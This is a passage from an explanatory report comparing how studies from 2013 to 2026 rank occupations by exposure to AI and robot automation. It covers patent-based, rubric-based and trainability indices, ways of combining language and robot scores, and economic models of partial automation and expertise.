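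They found that automation was worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks when each firm built its own system. Most of the savings came from partial automation. The two studies used different cost models and different estimates of how hard each task is, so the drop from 23% to 11% is not evidence that vision became a worse investment. When many firms shared one system, far more tasks were again worth automating, and the system typically did most of the work in each.

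Li and colleagues argue that partial automation is often the cheapest option even in the long run. A firm may therefore keep inspectors and radiographers for the difficult images indefinitely, though it may need fewer of them. This weakens the link between exposure and job loss for these workers.

### What general-purpose models change

Both studies based their cost estimates on training a vision model for a particular task. The 2024 calculations assumed a model with a 2014 design and 144 million parameters, the numbers it learns in training. General-purpose models now process photographs and text together, and a firm can describe a new inspection task in a sentence. For a simple task, that could remove most of the cost of data and training.

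Svanberg and colleagues thought it unlikely that general-purpose models would entirely replace specialised ones, partly because they expected progress to slow as training costs rose. The models have kept improving quickly, but their other argument, about data, still partly holds. One manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no outside developer would have had pictures of the whole catalogue. Today the manufacturer could give a general-purpose model the customer's photograph and pictures of the most likely parts. But if the catalogue contains thousands of nearly identical parts, the manufacturer may still have to train a system on its own images. Li and colleagues likewise note that ready-made models are good enough for some tasks, while many others need further investment.

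The 2024 scenarios give a rough idea of how much this matters. A general-purpose model spreads its development cost over all its users, as in the scenario where 88% of vision work was worth automating. But each firm still has to install cameras and connect the model to its own process, which is closer to the bare-bones project, where 49% was worth automating. If current models are accurate enough for most of the 420 tasks, the share worth automating today is probably well above 23%, though neither study tested this directly.

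Cheaper vision software does less for driving and picking, since it doesn't make the vehicle or the robot arm any cheaper.

### Control rooms and learning by trial and error

Some workers monitor and control equipment but do little physical handling. A power plant operator reads instruments and changes settings, and the plant's own machinery does the physical work. To take over such a task, AI needs a connection to the controls rather than a robot. Rubrics for language models tend to miss this kind of work because it involves little text.

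*What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, which first appeared in May 2026, scores these jobs differently. Its index measures how feasible it is to train a model on each task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Such training works best when a computer can simulate the task easily and check the result.

As in the language rubric, tasks that need a body score zero. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated every other task from 1 to 10 on eight criteria:

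- how objectively someone can check the result
- how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is available in digital form
- how similar one case is to the next
- how few decisions depend on earlier ones
- how quickly and precisely feedback arrives
- how easily software can operate the tools
- whether the task produces something that can be graded on its own

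The eight ratings count equally:

task score = (average rating - 1) ÷ 9 × 100

A task with a 7 on every criterion scores 67. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by their importance.

Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, score zero. The scores correlate at 0.91 with the GPT-4 version of beta, but both measures give physical tasks low scores. When the researchers counted only the tasks that don't need a body, the correlation fell to 0.38, and with gamma it was almost zero. So whether a language model can save time on a desk task is a poor guide to whether developers can easily train a model to do it. Chief executives and musicians, for example, score fairly high on beta but low on this index, partly because people disagree about what counts as a good strategy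 or song.

The occupations with the reverse pattern, below the median on beta and above it on the new index, include a large group in monitoring and control:

- in energy, the operators of power plants, gas plants and nuclear reactors, and the dispatchers who control the flow of electricity through the grid
- in transport, railroad conductors, the yardmasters who direct trains in rail yards, air traffic controllers, and supervisors of aircraft cargo handling

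An electricity grid dispatcher works from instruments that report demand and the load on each line as numbers. The dispatcher chooses from a limited set of actions, such as switching a line or asking a plant for more power, and soon sees whether the grid stays within its limits. A simulator can reproduce all of this and reward a model automatically, with no need for written text.

The result is firmer for some of these jobs than for others. Railroad conductors, power plant operators and gas plant operators show the pattern against alpha, beta, gamma and the human version of beta. Air traffic controllers and cargo supervisors show it against three of the four. Several kinds of counsellor also show it against all four, but score only 5 to 7 points above the median on the new index, so small changes in the ratings could move them below the median.

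Air traffic controllers' measured exposure depends heavily on the method. They rank 15th of all occupations for image generation and score well above average on the language version of AIOE, because both measures are based on the abilities the job requires. They look unexposed to language models only when raters consider their tasks one at a time.

Occupations with low beta and high trainability, including counsellors, made up 3.3% (about 3.1 million) of the 93.7 million US positions in a database of online professional profiles from October 2022. These positions paid $75,798 on average, compared with $93,783 for all positions in the database.

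Being in this group doesn't mean that AI will soon run power stations. The average occupation scores only 29 out of 100 on the index, so an occupation can count as high and still score far below payroll clerks, who score 75. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* also points out that building a training environment is a fixed cost, which pays off only if the task is common enough. Few people operate nuclear reactors. Regulators would also have to approve the change. A simulator can train a model only on the emergencies its designers thought to include, and operators are there partly to handle emergencies the designers didn't foresee.

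## How older forecasts ranked the same jobs, and why the order reversed

The best-known automation forecast before ChatGPT, published in 2013, ranked many manual jobs among the most automatable and gave roofers a 90% chance of being automatable. Ten years later, Eloundou and colleagues' scores put construction last among job families. Some of this change reflects faster progress in language than in robotics. The rest comes from a change in what researchers count as automation, since the 2013 forecast covered robots and the language scores do not.

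### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated the probability that computer-controlled equipment could take over each of 702 US occupations. They started with a workshop of engineers and machine learning researchers at Oxford, and labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, based on whether the best equipment of the day could do the job's tasks given enough data.

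They then described all 702 occupations by nine O\*NET variables, which stand for three bottlenecks, or kinds of work that machines found hard:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions
- creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

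A Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model, learned from the 70 labels how the answer varied with the nine variables. It gave occupations a probability near 1 if their ratings resembled those of jobs labelled automatable. At least 632 of the probabilities are therefore extrapolated from a small set of expert opinions.

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|
| Telemarketers, data entry keyers, hand sewers | 0.99 |
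| Accountants, paralegals | 0.94 |
| Roofers | 0.90 |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 0.79 |
| Surgeons | 0.004 |
| Recreational therapists | 0.003 |

Occupations scoring above 0.7 counted as high risk and employed 47% of US workers. This group included clerks as well as manual workers, while the safest jobs were mostly in care, management and science. The ranking was therefore not the exact opposite of today's language rankings, and telemarketers are at or near the top of both.

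Researchers who named manipulation as a bottleneck still rated many manual jobs as high risk, partly because they meant something narrower. Slides from a talk by Osborne specify that manipulation is hard in unstructured environments, and Long Finance's *Future of Employment* slides call nearly all logistics work "imminently automatable", including taxis, forklifts and tractors. Another set of slides by Osborne sketches how the risk falls as a job needs more perception and manipulation, from telemarketer through boilermaker to surgeon. Only very skilled handwork gave a job much protection. None of the nine variables recorded whether a job's surroundings keep changing, which is much of what makes roofing difficult for a robot.

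Frey and Osborne also expected employers to redesign the work. Building sites are irregular and exposed to the weather, but a firm can assemble parts of a house in a factory, where robots work under controlled conditions. *The Future of Employment* describes this method, prefabrication, as increasingly widespread, particularly in Japan. In Anthropic's terms, the forecast counted tasks that robots can do only in a space built for them.

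The forecast was also optimistic about cost. It cited past declines of about 10% a year in robot prices and predicted faster declines to come. Anthropic puts the past decline at 3% a year. After ten years, a robot's price would be 35% of the original at a 10% annual decline and 74% at 3%. One of the forecast's examples of a cheap general-purpose machine was Baxter, a $22,000 robot that workers taught movements by guiding its arms, but Baxter's maker closed in 2018.

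A 2016 OECD paper, *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, objected to scoring whole occupations. Jobs labeled high-risk often contain many tasks that are hard to automate, so the label may exaggerate the risk. When the paper let tasks differ between workers with the same job title, the share of jobs at high risk fell to 9% across 21 countries. That result concerns the level of risk far more than the ranking of jobs.

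### Suitability for machine learning

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, scored work for its suitability for machine learning rather than for robots. Machine learning is software that improves with experience instead of following a programmer's rules. Online crowd workers rated 2,069 work activities against 23 statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An activity is more suitable if, for example, someone can measure its inputs and results well enough for a machine to learn the link between them. The researchers averaged the ratings for each activity, then averaged over the activities and tasks in each occupation.

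| Highest scores | | Lowest scores | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concierges | 3.90 | Massage therapists | 2.78 |
| Mechanical drafters | 3.90 | Animal scientists | 3.09 |
| Funeral directors | 3.89 | Archaeologists | 3.11 |
| Credit authorisers | 3.78 | Public announcers | 3.13 |
| Brokerage clerks | 3.78 | Plasterers | 3.14 |

Neither end of this list is clearly manual or clearly office work. Brynjolfsson told MIT Sloan that services from companies like Google were already replacing much of what concierges do. It's harder to explain why funeral directors score so far above archaeologists. The researchers treated extensive physical activity as an obstacle, but it was only one of many considerations, whereas physical tasks automatically score zero under the later language rubric.

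The scores are also very close together. Half of all occupations score between 3.40 and 3.50, so a small change in the ratings could move a job past hundreds of others. Scores for single tasks vary almost three times as much (a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.11 for occupations), because most jobs combine suitable and unsuitable tasks, which average out. For this reason, Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected machine learning to redesign jobs more than eliminate them. They found almost no relationship between their scores and pay (a correlation of -0.14), while later language scores rise with pay.

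### Patents as evidence of what machines can do

Webb's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019) measures exposure without having a judge rate the work. It extracts verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of patents and calculates how common each pair is among the patents for a technology. It then looks for the same pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. If many AI patents are about diagnosing disease, a doctor's task of diagnosing patients adds to the doctor's AI exposure.

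Webb did this three times, with patents for robots, for software and for AI.

| Technology | Among the most exposed | Among the least exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Forklift drivers, crane operators, janitors | Payroll clerks, clergy |
| Software | Broadcast equipment operators, water treatment plant operators | Barbers, podiatrists |
| AI | Clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists, power plant operators | Food preparation workers, mail carriers, performers |

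The robot list resembles ROE's, which also has crane operators near the top. The AI list looks much less like the later language lists. Its top jobs involve testing samples, examining eyes and watching over machinery, and they don't include telemarketers or literature teachers. Many of them are monitoring jobs that task-based language scores miss.

### How weakly the old scores agree with the new

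Rai compared Webb's AI score with two later favourites across 773 occupations.

| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| AIOE and the GPT-4 scores of Eloundou and colleagues | 0.86 |
| Webb's AI score and AIOE | 0.03 |
| Webb's AI score and the GPT-4 scores | -0.03 |
| Webb's AI score and a simple index of cognitive abilities | 0.13 |

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, cites a much higher correlation of 0.31 between Webb's patent measure and that of Felten and colleagues. Schaal does not give the sample or the calculation, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. Felten and colleagues published another index before AIOE, and using a different version, a different set of occupations or employment weighting could change the result. The difference matters little here, because even at 0.31 one score would account for only about 10% of the variation in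 the other.

Rai argues that the correlation is low because people or language models judged the work for AIOE and the GPT-4 scores, and judges tend to rate cognitive work as exposed. The AI Occupational Capability Index of Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Like Webb, they compare texts, matching over 19,000 tasks against descriptions of 338 AI capabilities. Yet their scores correlate strongly with AIOE and the GPT-4 scores, and diverge from older measures of automation risk. So comparing texts doesn't by itself produce a ranking like Webb's. The content of the patents probably matters too, since inventors patent laboratory equipment and control systems as well as software for office work.

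The other measures often disagree too. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison of a decade of exposure measures, which found them weakly correlated with one another and in some cases negatively correlated. A study comparing one old index with one new one could therefore find agreement, no relationship or a reversal, depending on the pair.

### What reversed after 2013

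Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, looked for the reversal in units of work smaller than a task. Repairing a burst pipe is one work activity in O\*NET, but a plumber has to take the call, choose tools, find the leak, cut and fit a new section, test it and collect payment. Gao and Huang had four language models break 1,961 activities into such steps and vote on the best version, with three stronger models to settle disputes. An algorithm then grouped the resulting 15,817 steps by the similarity of their descriptions, without using exposure scores.

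They then compared the groups on several indices. Their own 2026 index combines ratings of the risk to a business with language models' ratings of what AI can do, and a high risk rating overrides any capability rating.

| Kind of work | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | GPT-4 scores, 2023 | Gao and Huang's index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work with tools | 0.703 | 0.086 | 0.058 |
| Monitoring physical equipment | 0.654 | 0.214 | 0.035 |
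| Planning and design | 0.287 | 0.497 | 0.504 |
| Analysing data | 0.340 | 0.543 | 0.601 |

The four kinds of work at the extremes changed places, but the rest of the ranking did not reverse. Across individual occupations, the correlation between the 2013 probabilities and the 2026 index is -0.08, so a job's old score is almost useless for predicting its new one. A complete reversal would give a correlation near -1. Clerical work helps explain why the reversal was incomplete, because it ranks high both in Frey and Osborne's risk estimates and on language scores. Gao and Huang find a clearer relationship with job content, in that the more of an occupation's steps involve language, the lower its 2013 probability tends to be (a correlation of -0.40 across 618 occupations).

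Gao and Huang acknowledge that some of the reversal comes from scope, since Frey and Osborne included mobile robots and the newer indices cover generative AI. But they point out that AIOE, which used no language model as a rater, already ranked the jobs at the extremes in the newer order. They also show that changes in O\*NET's descriptions since 2014 can't account for the result. The 2013 ranking, they show, had some predictive value, because employment grew more slowly in its high-risk jobs than in its low-risk ones.

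The AIOE comparison shows that language-model raters didn't cause the reversal, but it doesn't address the objection about scope, because AIOE also leaves out robots. ROE, from 2026, is a better test because it dates from the same period and covers robots. It ranks construction first, which is much closer to the 2013 view.

The order therefore reversed for two different reasons. Planning and design rose in the ranking because language models became able to do work that Frey and Osborne had considered safe from automation. Physical work with tools fell mainly because the newer indices leave out the machines that might do it. Robots have also spread more slowly than Frey and Osborne expected, but the fall from 0.703 to 0.058 doesn't measure that.

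Gao and Huang summarise their view in a formula:

exposure of a job = sum over four kinds of work of (share of the job × what machines can do × how far institutions allow it)

The four kinds are language, perception, physical action, and work that depends on human contact or accountability. Planning and design is 95% language, while work with tools is 56% physical action and 15% language. If machines improve at language, planning and design becomes more exposed even though the job stays the same. If they later improve at physical action, the order can change again. The researchers treat the formula as a way to organise the results and did not fit it to data, so it can't be used to predict when that would happen.

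### Moravec's paradox

The difference in progress between language and physical work is an example of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and board games, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. More generally, things people find easy, such as walking and grasping a cup, have been hard for machines, and some things people find hard have been easy.

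Moravec's explanation was that animals have been moving and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make the brain extremely good at it. Mathematics is so recent that selection has hardly improved the brain's ability to do it. People find grasping effortless because most of the computation happens without their awareness, but an engineer has to reproduce all of it. Schaal, following the researcher Ege Erdil, adds that almost everyone can walk well, while ability in mathematics varies enormously. This variation suggests that human brains are far from the best possible design for mathematics and that a machine has more room to overtake them.

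As a claim about easy and hard tasks, the paradox mostly describes results after the fact, and it depends on which examples one picks. Adding a short list of numbers is easy for both people and machines, and forecasting an earthquake to the day is hard for both, but essays on the paradox are unlikely to mention either. The paradox also doesn't specify in advance how easy a task has to be for people before it becomes hard for machines.

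Some predictions of the evolutionary explanation have failed. Machines were good at recognising objects in photographs years before they could tidy a room. The explanation implies that they should have learned vision late, because it is ancient and nearly everyone recognises a dog without effort. Chatbots also mastered ordinary conversation, another skill that almost all adults have, before robots could reliably load a dishwasher.

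The availability of data explains these cases better. The internet holds billions of photographs and a vast amount of text, much of it with captions or answers a model can learn from. It has no comparable record of how hard each finger presses when someone picks up an egg. Frey and Osborne argued similarly that, outside their bottlenecks, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task, given enough data. Their example was driving, where detailed maps of the road network had made navigation much simpler.

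The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If evolution is the main obstacle, handwork should stay difficult for a long time, because nobody can change how long humans have been evolving. If the obstacle is missing data, it should shrink as companies record people and robots at work. Figure's household robot completed many more tasks after the company added video of people to its training data, which fits the second explanation, though one company's test is weak evidence. Even with enough data, robots would still need hardware that can survive a full working day.

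Gao and Huang more generally criticise forecasts that assume machines' current strengths and weaknesses will last. Forecasts from 2013 judged which jobs would stay safe by what machines could do at the time, and workers who followed them into planning and design moved into work that is now the most exposed. A forecast that uses Moravec's paradox to call plumbing safe could go wrong in the same way. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) likewise argues that exposure scores quickly lose their validity and need regular revision.

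### Schaal's index

Schaal tried to avoid this problem with an index that rests on theory and not on what AI can currently do. Three language models scored about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four factors. Each factor gets 0, 1 or 2, where 2 is the most automatable:

- **Performance variance (PV):** how much trained professionals differ at the task. Routine blood draws get 0, and developing trading strategies gets 2.
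- **Tacit knowledge (TK):** how little the task depends on experience that is hard to put into words. Data entry gets 2, because a beginner can do it by following instructions.
- **Data abundance (DA):** how many digital examples exist. Debugging software gets 2, and adjusting a machine by feel and sound gets 0.
- **Algorithmic gap (AG):** how small the human brain's natural advantage is. Technical writing gets 2, and plumbing repairs get 0.

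The score of an occupation is a weighted average:

E = sum over tasks of [w × 0.25 × (PV + TK + DA + AG)] ÷ sum over tasks of w

The weight w is 2 for a core task and 1 for any other. Suppose a heating engineer has only two tasks. The core task, fitting a boiler, scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.5. The other task, writing quotations, scores 1, 1, 2 and 2, an average of 1.5. The engineer's score is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5) ÷ 3 = 0.83 out of 2.

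| Highest exposure | Lowest exposure |
|---|---|
| Online merchants | Riggers |
| Logistics analysts | Power-line installers and repairers |
| Graphic designers | Quarry rock splitters |
| Market research analysts | Refractory materials repairers |
| Pharmacy technicians | Oil and gas roustabouts |

Among broad groups, management, STEM and the sciences rank highest, and maintenance, agriculture and construction rank lowest. The ranking of pharmacy technicians is probably a mistake. The three models' scores differed more for that job than for any other, and the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to give high scores to any job with "technician" in its title.

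The index correlates at 0.72 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Schaal takes this as support for having language models rate tasks, since the two sets of instructions are so different. But they share an important feature. Schaal instructs the models to give 0 for the algorithmic gap to any task that needs significant physical manipulation, and 0 for data abundance to tasks that people mostly demonstrate physically. A task with both zeros can score at most 1 out of 2. Construction therefore ranks low partly because the instructions assume Moravec's paradox, so the ranking isn't evidence that the paradox is true.

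Performance variance is also a doubtful stand-in for evolution. Traders' returns differ partly because of luck. Phlebotomists may all draw blood about equally well because they had the same training and those who couldn't do it left. Schaal acknowledges that some of the theory behind the factors has not been rigorously tested.

Tacit knowledge correlates negatively with the other three factors. Physical jobs, for example, often need little formal experience, which raises their tacit-knowledge score, but they score lower on the other factors. A middling total can therefore mean either that a job is average on every factor or that it is high on some and low on others.

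Schaal reports that the paper's index is negatively related to three older measures, those of Frey and Osborne, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and Felten and colleagues (AIOE), and interprets this as a change in the pattern of automation. But the negative signs come from a regression that includes all the other indices at once, so the AIOE coefficient shows how AIOE relates to Schaal's index among jobs with the same score from Eloundou and colleagues. The plain correlation between AIOE and Schaal's index is almost certainly positive. If Schaal's index correlates at 0.72 with the Eloundou scores and AIOE correlates with them at 0.86, as Rai found, then across the same occupations the correlation can't be below 0.26. AIOE belongs with the newer rankings despite its date, and the difference between language and cognitive indices and those that include robots matters more than the difference between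 old and new.

### Two rankings in current OECD reports

The OECD still publishes both rankings. Its July 2026 report, *Skills in the AI age*, has a section on why the jobs most exposed to AI are not necessarily those at high risk of automation. An OECD presentation by Bahar (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market*, describes higher-skilled workers as more exposed to AI on one slide and lower-skilled workers as at greater risk of automation on the next.

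| | Risk of automation | Exposure to generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | AI, robots and other automation | Generative AI |
| Method | Experts rate about 100 skills and abilities, weighted by their importance in each job | Share of tasks that AI could make at least twice as fast |
| High | Construction and extraction; farming, fishing and forestry | Programming, translating and interpreting |
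| Low | Community and social service; management | Cleaning and operating equipment |

About a quarter of workers in OECD countries were exposed to generative AI in 2022–2024, meaning that it could help with at least 20% of their tasks. In the report, the two rankings are compatible because one concerns assistance and the other replacement, and a technology can make programmers faster without replacing them. The automation ranking also includes robots, which the generative AI ranking doesn't. "Risk" is a strong word for the automation measure, which averages experts' ratings of skills much as ROE averages relatedness scores.

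The automation ranking describes 2021 and uses an expert survey that the OECD published in 2022, so it predates ChatGPT. The OECD notes that the ranking doesn't fully reflect generative AI. A 2026 report includes it, which shows that officials still use the older order but adds no new evidence that the order is right.

The two rankings can easily end up in the same policy document. In September 2026, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe drew on the OECD for a draft resolution that describes construction and agriculture as possibly less exposed to AI. The draft also cites a figure of 27% for the share of employment in the jobs at highest risk of automation. A builder could be relatively safe according to the first statement and among the most threatened according to the second.

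The OECD's newer exposure measure, also from 2026, combines language, social and physical capabilities in one index. It measures the gap between what an occupation requires and what current AI can do, so a lower number means higher exposure. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that the gap has effectively closed for office and administrative support. The gap is 2.0 for production work and 2.5 for food preparation, but 5.8 for legal work and 6.4 for community and social service.

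Clerks and factory workers therefore both rank near the exposed end, while lawyers, who rank near the top for language exposure, rank far below them. That order is closer to Frey and Osborne's than to the language rankings, probably because the new index, like theirs, counts physical as well as cognitive capabilities and treats social demands as a barrier.

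## Jobs that mix desk work and physical work

Anthropic estimates that about 80% of US working time is spent on tasks that robots or language models could do or help with. The two technologies mostly apply to different tasks, so a nurse or an electrician has two exposure scores, each covering part of the job. Anyone who wants a single prediction for such a job has to combine the scores, and the job's ranking depends on the method.

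Anthropic's figure counts hours and includes robots. It is easy to confuse with a result from the 2023 task ratings that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models. That result, which Lund and colleagues call the most widely cited estimate, counts workers and leaves out robots.

### The fifth that neither technology reaches

Anthropic describes the remaining 20% of working time as highly interpersonal work and work that needs physical skills today's robots lack. By the study's figures, about 12% of all work is work that no robot can do, even in a controlled space. If language models can't help with any of that 12%, physical work makes up roughly 12 of the 20 points, and the other 8 are mostly work with people. If they can help with some of it, the interpersonal share is larger.

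The 80% also includes tasks, taking up about 23% of working time, that robots can do only in spaces built for them. Without those tasks, the combined figure falls to about 57%, unless language models can help with some of them.

How much interpersonal work stays with people depends partly on what people want, as well as on what machines can do. Public support for robots at work is growing, as Hale (2026) reports in *People are warming up to robots at work*, but trust remains low for caregiving and other roles that require empathy, and more capable robots might not raise that trust quickly.

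Jobs that mix desk and physical work also have some of the least reliable scores. Lund and colleagues report that scores from the three newer models Yin and colleagues tested differed most for supervisors and for occupations that combine cognitive and physical tasks. Lund and colleagues think this is because such work relies on judgement and relationships, which a list of tasks doesn't capture. Another, simpler reason may be that mostly manual tasks get no credit, so the rater has to guess how much of a mixed task is manual.

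### Three ways to combine two scores

A forecaster can take the higher of the two scores, add the shares of work that each technology covers, or look at the share that neither covers. The job-family scores from Sartor and colleagues show how much this choice matters. The table lists the job families of four occupations, and its last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Job family | AI exposure (AIOE) | Robot exposure (ROE) | Higher score | Sum |
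|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction (electricians) | -1.33 | 1.12 | 1.12 | -0.21 |
| Transportation and material moving (truck drivers) | -0.73 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.28 |
| Office and administrative support (customer service representatives) | 0.69 | -0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Healthcare practitioners (nurses) | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Construction ranks first of the four by the higher of its two scores and last by their sum. The sums are all close to zero because jobs that score high on one index tend to score about as far below zero on the other. Adding the scores also makes little sense, because a builder's low AI score then cancels out a high robot score, even though having little paperwork doesn't protect a builder from robots.

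These scores are relative, so they can't show how much of a job neither technology covers. That requires shares of working time. The shares below are invented, but they roughly follow the published evidence:

- **Customer service representatives** score between 67% and 75% for observed exposure, going by the ranking in thetimes.gr's *New Anthropic Study Reveals the 10 Jobs Most Affected by AI* (2026). Because Anthropic gives assisted tasks only half weight, Claude must be in use on at least that much of the job.
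- **Truck drivers** score high on both ROE and Anthropic's robot index.
- **Nurses** score slightly above average for language (0.27 on AIOE's language version), and today's robots can do little of their work.
- **Electricians** belong to the family with the lowest language scores. Their robot share is the least certain, because construction ranks first on ROE but Anthropic finds that robots can do little general repair. The electrician here is self-employed and writes all the quotes, so the language share is higher than the family average.

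| Occupation (invented shares of working time) | Language models | Robots | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representative | 85% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Truck driver | 15% | 80% | 15% | 20% |
| Nurse | 35% | 5% | 0% | 60% |
| Electrician | 15% | 30% | 0% | 55% |

The "both" column is the part of the job that the two previous columns each include. For the truck driver, it consists of planning routes and keeping logs, which a chatbot could do but a self-driving truck would also do for itself. Each rule puts the four jobs in a different order:

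| Rule | Most exposed | Second | Third | Least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | Customer service (85%) | Truck driver (80%) | Nurse (35%) | Electrician (30%) |
| Sum of the shares | Truck driver (95%) | Customer service (85%) | Electrician (45%) | Nurse (40%) |
| Smallest share covered by neither | Customer service (15%) | Truck driver (20%) | Electrician (55%) | Nurse (60%) |

Using only the higher score ignores the second technology. This matters most for the electrician, whose work is more evenly divided between the two. The sum puts the truck driver first only because it counts the driver's paperwork twice. If no task were exposed to both technologies, the sum and the uncovered share would rank the jobs in the same order. The nurse and the electrician are only 5 points apart under every rule, so a small change to the invented shares could reverse their order.

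The uncovered share is the most useful of the three for judging whether an employer could do without the worker. But it doesn't distinguish tasks that a machine takes over from tasks that it only speeds up. Suppose robots completely take over the tasks they can reach, while language models halve the time needed for the tasks they can reach. The truck driver would then have 20% of the original hours left, the customer service representative 57.5%, the electrician 62.5% and the nurse 77.5%. The driver would have far less work left than the representative, although the representative has the smaller uncovered share.

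Researchers can also derive the weights from data. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study that combined five older exposure measures, giving the most weight to the most informative ones. The combination explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, substantially more than any single measure.

### Why the remaining tasks can become more valuable

All three rules assume that automating one task leaves the value of the others unchanged, as do the five indices that BLS combined. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, assume instead that the tasks in a job depend on one another. Their model builds on one that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The qualities of the tasks multiply:

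output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × ... × quality of task n

If any task fails completely, the output is zero. The quality of a task done by hand is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. A machine does a task at a fixed quality, and the worker spreads the time saved over the remaining tasks.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas works through the algebra using the example of a worker who spends one hour on each of five tasks and does each at a quality of 1. A machine can do any of the tasks equally well.

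| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | none | 1, without a worker |

On an ordinary exposure index, this job would be 60% exposed if machines could do three of its five tasks. In the model, automating those three makes the worker more than six times as productive. Automating just one task raises output even if the machine does it worse than the worker, as long as the machine's quality is above 41% of the worker's, because the worker then does the other four tasks better.

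Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that the usual indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because in their model, doubling the time spent on a task always doubles its quality. A nurse who spends five hours with a patient instead of one is unlikely to provide care that is five times better.

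*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for the whole economy. Automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work in the other steps, while automating all of them lowers it. Until machines can do every step, the shortage of essential human work limits growth.

Checking AI's work can itself become one of the tasks left to people, as it did at Anthropic, though an AI company is hardly a typical employer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the AI agents staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose, but human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

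### Why the order of tasks matters

The amount of checking also depends on which tasks are next to each other. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. If AI does several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the last result. A data scientist could have AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then check only the report.

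Suppose AI succeeds at each of three steps 95% of the time, a check takes five minutes, and the worker reruns whatever fails. Checking each step separately takes about 16 minutes on average. Checking only the final result takes about 6 minutes, even though all three steps succeed only 86% of the time. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better, to avoid an extra check.

Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in records of Claude use. AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did less of the work when those steps were more scattered. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model infer it. They got similar results from business processes that practitioners had documented in order.

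Physical tasks can break up these chains. A nurse may take a patient's temperature, record it, give a medicine and record that too, while an electrician can write the week's quotes and invoices in one sitting. The same amount of desk work may therefore be harder to automate in nursing than in electrical work, but none of the three rules would show this difference.

### When pay or employment falls instead

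Higher productivity raises employment only if the quantity sold grows by more than output per worker. Suppose automation doubles what each worker produces and the price halves. Employers then need 50% more workers if customers buy three times as much, but 40% fewer if customers buy only 20% more.

Pay can fall even when demand grows if automation removes the tasks that few people can do. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the harder problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the more skilled checking and pricing and kept the counting and stocking.

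| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to who can do the remaining work. If the remaining tasks need more expertise, fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If they need less, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises. This pattern held across 303 occupations. They measured expertise from the wording of the task descriptions, without judging the tasks themselves, and treated rare, field-specific words as a sign of expertise.

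They acknowledge another possible explanation, that computers made accounting clerks so productive that employers needed fewer of them. They also found that occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink, whatever the effect on expertise. So an occupation that loses enough expert tasks can still lose jobs.

Their model assumes that the remaining tasks stay in the same job, but employers can sometimes pool them. If ten customer service representatives each spend 15% of their time on calls that no machine can handle, those calls add up to one and a half full-time jobs. The calls may become more valuable, and the people who still take them may earn more, but most of the ten could lose their jobs.

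### A nurse's records and an electrician's quotes

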